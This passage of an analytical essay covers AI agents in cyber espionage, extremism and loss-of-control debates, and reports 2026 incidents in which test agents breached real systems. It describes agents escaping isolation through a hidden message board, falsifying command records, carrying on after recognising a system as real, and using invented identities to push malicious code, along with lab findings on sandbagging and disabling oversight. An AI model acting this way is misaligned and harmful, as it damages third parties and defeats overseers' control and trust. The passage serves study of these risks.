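GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware, and to rewrite any that they detected. Attackers used to have to rebuild a tool by hand each time defenders learned to recognise it. In terms of deterrence theory, automating that work weakens deterrence by denial.

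These later cases address some of the criticism of the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of them, and in July 2026 Microsoft also reported on one of GTG-20006's methods, using compromised hotel WiFi to reach guests' devices. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the campaign existed, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's account of how much of it the AI did.

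Anthropic says that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible but hard to verify, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. It adds that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to attack and how to profit from the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to its severity. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they provide little evidence of what those models could do for the same users.

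### Torres and "agential risk"

If attacks need fewer skilled people, more people can attempt them, and it matters more who those people are. Torres (2016) took up this question in *Agential Risks*, well before language-model agents existed. The paper concerns existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Torres objected that scholars of these risks had examined dangerous technologies closely but mentioned the possible users only in passing, as "terrorists" or "psychopaths".

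Torres proposed studying the user and the technology together. In one thought experiment, a peaceful world with many weapons that could destroy it is safer than a warlike world with only one, although a count of weapons would suggest the opposite. Torres also distinguished terror, meaning deliberate destruction, from error. Few actors would want to destroy everything, because most states and terrorist groups have political goals that require people to survive, but far more could do it by accident.

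This differs from agentic risk, which depends on who or what chose the steps that led to a harm. Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology that an agent could use. On this view, an AI system is a tool until it reaches human-level intelligence, when it becomes an agent. Today's AI agents are hard to classify under these definitions. GTG-1002's operators supplied the purpose, as Torres's agents do, but the AI system they used chose many of the actions.

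Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives a calculation to show how dangerous error could be. Suppose that 500 people out of ten billion have access to a "doomsday button", and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. A given person then has a 99% chance of getting through the decade without pressing it. If the 500 people err independently of one another, the chance that all of them get through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

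0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

The chance that at least one person presses the button is therefore 1 − 0.0066, or about 99%. On the same assumptions, 69 people would be enough to raise the chance to just over 50%.

The result depends on the 500 people acting independently. Suppose instead that they all follow the same warning system and press the button only if it gives a false alarm, which has a 1% chance of happening in a decade. Each person still has a 1% chance of pressing, but either they all press or none of them does, so the risk to civilisation falls from 99% to 1%.

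It also depends on a single error being enough. Suppose the 500 people work in 250 pairs, and the button works only if both members of a pair make the mistake in the same decade. If each person still has a 0.01 chance of making the mistake and their errors are independent, each pair has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, chance of failing. The chance that any of the 250 pairs fails is 1 − 0.9999^250, or about 2.5%.

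Neither assumption fits AI agents well. Many people use the same few models, so their agents are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A decade with no failure is therefore more likely than it would be if errors were independent, but when failures do occur, many may occur together. Large harms also usually take several successful steps, and someone could notice at any of them. Torres's calculation is still a good argument against judging a technology only by how rarely one user gets it wrong, since cheap agents could have a very large number of users.

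### Armed groups and unreliable tools

Rickli and Knappe argue that unreliable AI is less of an obstacle for malicious actors than for states. A state has to trust and understand a system before relying on it, whereas terrorists and criminals mainly want disruption and don't need near-perfect reliability. They cite the Islamic State's early use of social media, and criminals with basic coding skills who used agentic AI to develop ransomware for sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a ransomware seller with only basic coding skills. None of these cases involves an armed group using agents, and Rickli and Knappe present that possibility as an extrapolation.

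The argument works for some tasks. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages doesn't mind if nearly all of them fail. But GTG-1002, which was working for a state according to Anthropic, also accepted a tool that invented results, because a failed attempt did it little harm and people could check the successes. Tolerance for unreliable tools seems to depend on the consequences of failure, which vary at least as much with the task as with who is doing it.

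An armed group can also face tasks where failure has serious consequences. Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on longer-range missiles. Anthropic doesn't name the organisation behind the cell, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* identifies it from context as the Iran-backed Houthi militia. The cell assigned different instances of the model to write code, do research and review the code. After a guided rocket test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why, which suggests that reliability mattered to them. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

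Terrorist groups' record in cyberspace also fits the argument poorly. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Yeo (2026) notes that the Islamic State's United Cyber Caliphate, active in 2016 and 2017, achieved little beyond defacing websites and stealing data. Yeo cites a 2017 assessment that terrorists had never caused physical destruction by cyber means, and considers it still largely valid. The groups may have been willing to use crude tools, but they lacked expertise. If agents change this, it will be mainly by supplying that expertise, but an unreliable agent is least useful to people who cannot recognise its mistakes. GTG-1002's operators could check Claude's claims, which a group without hackers would find much harder.

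### Agents in extremist recruitment

Recruitment looks like a better fit for unreliable agents, because a clumsy message usually costs the sender only one reader. Yeo describes a possible "agentic proselytiser", a system that would find people vulnerable to radicalisation, contact them through invented personas and keep up a personal conversation with each. At present this is a projection. The uses of AI that Yeo documents are more ordinary:

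- A media outlet that supports the Islamic State appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate its August 2023 announcement of a new leader.
- The Islamic State has used artificial news presenters to broadcast in several languages.
- Far-right extremists have generated hateful memes and neo-Nazi images.

These uses reduce the work of producing and translating propaganda, but people still decide whom to approach. Yeo finds no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation, though some people have become more extreme while talking to ordinary chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and his chatbot companion encouraged him. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. No recruiter had deployed the chatbots in these cases, and the chatbots had not initiated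 contact. In Yeo's assessment, they reinforced beliefs that these people already held.

The argument for expecting more is that agents could save recruiters labour. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, one of the Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016, won followers through informal contact on Facebook and Telegram. An agent could keep up such contact with thousands of people, far more than one person can manage. But Wanndy's followers also saw him as a religious authority, and an agent that misquoted scripture might quickly lose that standing. An agent that befriended an undercover police officer could expose the whole network. Recruiters can probably tolerate errors when approaching large numbers of people, but much less when bringing someone into the group.

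Yeo acknowledges that an agentic proselytiser would also have to make credible first contact with people, which means creating and running social media accounts undetected. Influence operations directed by humans have already tried something similar. Anthropic describes a French advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and ran more than 250 fake commenting accounts to promote them. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers, although it intervened early. A more worrying precedent is an operation that cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Because these contacts already trusted him, the operation did not have to win over strangers.

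Yeo proposes banning AI agents from making first contact with people, even for harmless purposes, and wants platforms to tie each account to a human. The ban would also cover a charity's outreach agent or a shop's sales agent. That is a heavy restriction to impose against agentic proselytisers, which nobody has yet observed. Yeo also recommends better detection of coordinated fake accounts, which would be useful even if such agents never appear.

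## Loss of control: what the term covers and how the argument runs

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control, in the sense that worries many AI researchers, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. GTG-1002 was not a case of this, because its operators could have stopped their agents at any time.

This is a demanding definition. If a company can no longer stop its agents but its cloud provider can, the agents are still under someone's control. A lapse that ends when an engineer shuts the system down doesn't qualify either. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them. They set aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control of the outcome.

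Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, compared definitions and found that others are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that cheats on a test arguably meets that description already. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, it would cover the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) depends only on whether the human operator can still prevent or constrain the outcome, not on whether anyone else can.

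Some of the confusion comes from not asking who had control to begin with. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it always belongs to someone, at some level. If an agent encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital loses control of its admissions, but the health ministry can still send patients elsewhere. Disruption alone can cause this loss, even if the agent gains no control. The definition is too broad to guide security policy, since a long power cut would also count as a loss of control, but asking who has lost control of what is still useful.

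### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*.

| Degree | Harm and recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can stop at little or no cost | A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at a high price | In an invented scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but recovery is slow |
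| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | An AI system sets off a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter that follows permanently ruins humanity's prospects |

The database incident happened in 2025. Stix and colleagues mention nuclear winter only as an example of an existential catastrophe. It would count as strict loss of control if an AI system caused it.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI to find the boundaries between degrees of loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of the term, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 fell into the bounded category and four ended in human extinction. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold that the American government once used for cyberattacks of national importance.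 The least harmful of the 12 would cause about $30 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation, the only degree that has occurred so far, should not count as loss of control.

The degrees are helpful, but the numbers behind them are weaker than they look. Stix and colleagues describe each scenario by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt, but they use the same dollar estimate for both. The estimate therefore cannot distinguish a short, devastating event from a mild one that nobody can end, even though the definition of loss of control depends on that difference.

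### What losing control meant before AI

In the defence documents that Stix and colleagues reviewed, loss of control can mean that an adversary seizes a nuclear or autonomous weapon, or interferes with command and control. Security scholars also worried mostly about people and organisations. An officer or a thief might use a weapon without orders. A command system might break down, so that orders never arrive or nobody is alive to give them. An organisation's own procedures might cause an accident without anyone disobeying.

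In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the central difficulty of nuclear command as the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. In the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks, which stop a thief but also a loyal commander who has lost contact with Washington. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could always retaliate. By most accounts, it would let a small crew launch missiles if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions Perimeter as a sign that the question of automation in nuclear command is old.

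Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined how well the American military had met the "never" requirement. It compared two theories. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they train hard, learn from mistakes and add backups. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack between one step and the next. Sagan's evidence mostly supported Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

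Much of this applies to AI agents. An agent's owner wants it to finish every task and never do anything else, so choosing between tight and loose permissions is a version of Feaver's dilemma. Sagan's findings on backups also apply. The alarm at Duluth was a safety device, and it nearly caused the aircraft to launch. AI developers often use one model to monitor another, and if both miss the same problems, the monitor adds less protection than it appears to.

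The comparison has limits. An agent may find a way past the obstacles it meets, including safeguards, whereas a warhead can't get around its own lock. Nuclear safeguards also rely on the officer and the weapon being separate, so that a two-person rule restrains the officer and a lock restrains anyone who steals the weapon. An agent fills both roles. Requiring two copies of a model to agree would also give less protection than requiring two officers to agree, since whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. Finally, "never" is much easier to define for a warhead, which must not detonate without a valid order, than for an agent, because nobody could write a complete list of what an agent must not do.

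### Four premises and their critics

The argument that loss of control is becoming more likely rests on four premises:

1. States and firms are delegating more tasks, and more important ones, to agents.
2. Nobody can fully specify or verify how an agent will behave.
3. Agents act faster than people can correct them.
4. Rivalry discourages states and firms from stopping.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute much of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but argue that loss of control requires two steps, from capability to power and from power to harm. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first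 step, so they try to give AI systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can block it by limiting the power AI systems have.

**Delegation.** In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had studied about 50 uses of software to predict how people will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

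This is good evidence about hospitals and courts, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. Their objection therefore does not refute the premise for military use, which matters most to security studies. Armed forces at war have reasons to accept risks that a hospital would refuse. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein quotes the American admiral in charge of the war against Iran, who praised AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. The admiral was talking about sifting data, so the quotation is evidence of demand for speed, but not yet of delegation to agents.

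Testing can miss what an agent has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its success in training had hidden that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control doesn't require complete knowledge of a system. Engineers already rely on audits, monitoring, minimal access rights and reversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous misunderstandings to show up early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its makers will redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important.

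The paperclip example assumes that an agent behaves in tests as it will behave later, and there is growing evidence against that. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour in training can produce models that evade the monitoring instead. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. Nobody knows whether methods for detecting deception will improve faster than models' ability to deceive.

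Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved somewhat closer to the premise. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after the 2026 incidents in which agents entered outside systems, they argued that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But they also accepted that controlling agents is not a solved problem. The existence of known methods is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had strong reasons to use them and evidently didn't use them well enough. Sagan described this kind of organisational failure.

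If an agent takes one action per second and someone notices a problem after ten minutes, the agent has already taken 600 actions. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) warn that autonomous military systems may operate too fast for effective human oversight. Engineers have handled fast machines before, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast tasks while people control the overall system, and the circuit breakers that stock exchanges adopted after the crash of 2010.

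An exchange can use a circuit breaker because it knows which number to watch and can safely stop trading for a while. This is harder with an agent working across several networks, which has no single number to watch and could be dangerous to stop halfway if it is helping to run air defences. The premise is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks in which a pause is harmful. It matters less for slow failures, because a fast emergency stop would be little help to people who didn't know when to use it. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control could happen gradually, and that the moment when control is lost may be hard to pinpoint, especially beforehand.

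Kritski and Almeida write that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. Bengio and colleagues note that organisations using AI may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that cost time or money.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond by comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. States raced to build the weapons, but they did not race to build power plants, because an accident mainly harms the country where it happens. They expect the harm from civilian AI accidents to be similarly local. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to close.

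The comparison fails if accidents cross borders, and an agent on the internet can damage a foreign network as easily as a domestic one. But cross-border harm also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control could start in one country and affect all of them, so each has an interest in preventing it elsewhere. Some people seem to recognise this. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers signed an open letter calling for an international effort to pace the most advanced AI. It also notes that Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control" in a speech, which some took as a reference to humanity losing control of AI. Neither amounts to an agreement, and adoption races can continue despite such warnings. Rivalry makes these races harder to stop, but not impossible, as the Cold War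 arms treaties show.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all four premises are true, they don't quite establish that serious loss of control will become more likely. They are reasons to expect slower correction and more errors, some of them damaging, but they don't explain why people couldn't eventually stop an agent. The argument needs another premise about why agents would stay in operation, for example that they will learn to resist removal, or that people will depend on them too much to switch them off.

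Yasir Atalan of CSIS has complained that the extreme scenarios lack demonstrated mechanisms. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay whose title refers to the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, similarly demands actual pathways to disaster. The essay disclaims any expertise in AI, but researchers in the field have found the same gap. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios that Stix and colleagues found were concrete enough to analyse. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of what people care about, without explaining how.

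Laboratory experiments have shown parts of a mechanism for loss of control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also thought that current systems couldn't combine these abilities over long periods in the real world. The incidents of that summer have made the second judgement look too confident, but they don't show that regaining control was extremely costly or impossible.

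Critics can reasonably ask for a step-by-step account of strict loss of control that they can test, but not for a full demonstration, since that would be the catastrophe itself. Atalan's complaint is therefore strong against confident predictions of extinction and weaker against bounded loss of control, because people already know how cyberattacks and infrastructure failures spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The label is fair, but it doesn't justify waiting. Waiting did not affect the asteroid's path, but companies will keep building and deploying more capable agents while researchers study them.

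Stix and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that AI systems will eventually have enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Even if researchers solved misalignment, an ordinary malfunction could still cause it. They therefore think society will very likely face such a threat at some point.

This conclusion depends on whether the risk shrinks over time. If it stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one event is about 39% over 50 years (1 − 0.99^50) and about 63% over a century. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% over any period, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%. Better safeguards would reduce the yearly risk, and more capable agents with more access would increase it. Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards will improve faster than agents' capabilities and access grow.

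### What experts believe

Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

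In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview from September 2026, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and ranks it with an alien landing. He holds this view even though he has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, so people who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

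The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, who wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, said that people in the industry earnestly believe AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Cotra knows the incident unusually well, but her percentage is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure how close an incident is to a takeover.

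### When an attacker cannot recall an agent

Goldstein's "crisis of control" includes malicious people who use AI for attacks and models that evade their developers. Grouping them usually confuses two problems with different remedies, but misuse can become loss of control when an attacker releases an agent and can't recall it.

Suppose a criminal group builds an agent that breaks into company networks, steals data and copies itself to each new machine. The group directs the copies through a server. Then the police seize the server, or a mistake in the software makes the copies ignore the command to stop. The copies keep following their last instructions. The attack was misuse while the group directed it, but now nobody does. It becomes loss of control in the strong sense if removing the copies is also extremely costly or impossible.

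This has happened with much simpler programs. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, on the early internet. It copied itself far more often than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the congested network delayed them. A worm like this depends on a fixed set of weaknesses and runs out of targets once people repair them, but an agent could look for new weaknesses.

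An agent also has a disadvantage compared with a worm, which is tiny, because a capable language model needs powerful hardware. If the agent uses a company's model over the internet, the company can close the account. The attacker could avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but the agent would then have to find suitable machines to run it on. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The agent could instead hijack machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes tests in which agents given some ready-made tools broke into machines and copied themselves in about 37% of attempts.

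Few attackers would want this result. A ransomware group has to stay in contact with its victims to collect payment, and a state has to worry that its agent will come back to its own networks. Bengio and colleagues mention possible exceptions, including people who think reducing human control over AI is desirable in itself. An accidental release seems more likely than a deliberate one, for the same reason that Torres expected more danger from error than from terror.

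States might also have military reasons to give up the ability to recall an agent. An agent inside an enemy's isolated network cannot contact its makers, so they would have to let it work without supervision, which is the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, worked inside such a network and also spread to computers far outside it. Its makers had set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. An expiry date is a sensible safeguard for an agent as well, but only if the agent cannot change it. An agent might try to do so, just as the research agent tried to extend its own running time.

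Restricting access to powerful models might prevent some of these releases, but it would not stop copies already running. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the blog that continues their essay, admit that attackers can skip the slow adoption that delays other uses of AI. They still prefer resilience to restriction, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and rival states can match the leading models within months. Their case is strong for an agent that nobody can recall, because repairing weak systems and detecting intruders works whether or not anyone is still giving the agent orders.

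## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several companies and one government, although nobody had told them to attack these targets. Most of the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, which developers run before releasing a model to find out what safeguards it needs. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of data (the flag) on a practice machine and tell the agent to break in and retrieve it. They switch off some of the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, which would otherwise hide what it can do.

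### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a specified software weakness. OpenAI intended its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, although they could install software from a service inside the company's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used that service to leave each other messages and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

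OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They started with users' login details that were exposed online, then ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

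The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs straight away. Yet according to the technical report, the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

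Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

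OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required. The security team wiped the message board while repairing the service after an outage on 4 July, but its leaders did not understand what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI largely agrees.

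Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company went public on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

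Part of the remaining dispute is about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, whereas METR thinks the agents were trying more to understand the scorer than to steal answers. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The team delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained command records falsified by the agents under investigation. The falsifications METR found were small trials, but it can't rule out having missed larger ones.

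### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The task was again to capture a flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

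The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, the oldest, Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but carried on.

Mythos 5 published a software package containing malicious code on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned that the environment must be staged, partly because the computers showed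 the year as 2026.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it determined that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed them. A later review of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to The New Indian Express.

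Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out" of their testing environment. Anthropic says they went through an open path and never deliberately tried to escape, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. It argues more broadly that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This is convincing for the start of each run, when the models had good reason to think everything was fictional, but much less convincing for Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that would have made a human participant suspicious, such as trying to raise money for a phone number so it could open an email account.

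Anthropic is somewhat reassured that only its newest model stopped, though this was in a single run. Newer models from other companies are not obviously more restrained. The New Indian Express reports that in a later, entirely simulated British evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software supply chains in 29.2% of runs.

### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It was testing seven models in a total of 122 runs, each of which required an agent to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI set loose limits on the agents. It gave them internet access to download tools, had the developers' filters switched off, and did not tell them to leave real people alone.

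AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figures are better evidence of how far an agent may go than of how often agents act outside the scope.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

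The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports AISI's view that this was the clearest case it had seen of an agent using potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI doesn't know when, or how far, the agent treated its surroundings as real. It is also unclear how much the test itself contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

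Staging is a poor explanation of that summer's events, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI sells no models, and Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew whose agents were behind it. As with the GTG-1002 campaign, the companies do gain from looking formidable, and their language about the events may be open to question.

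### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began with a research task rather than a hacking test. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, which included searching the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme.

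Services Australia's Medicare web portal blocked an OpenAI agent from certain information, and the agent found a way around the block, ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read some internal program files and settings, retrieved data that was not public, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

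The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Almost 100 pages of correspondence, which the government released on 23 November, show that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to hear about it. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

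On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of agentic AI. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government server five weeks earlier, but the government did not yet know about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's systems had not detected it and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants to know why.

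The extent of the activity is still not fully clear. Marles said that contacts with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it non-public. An Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law.

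### Cases with thinner evidence

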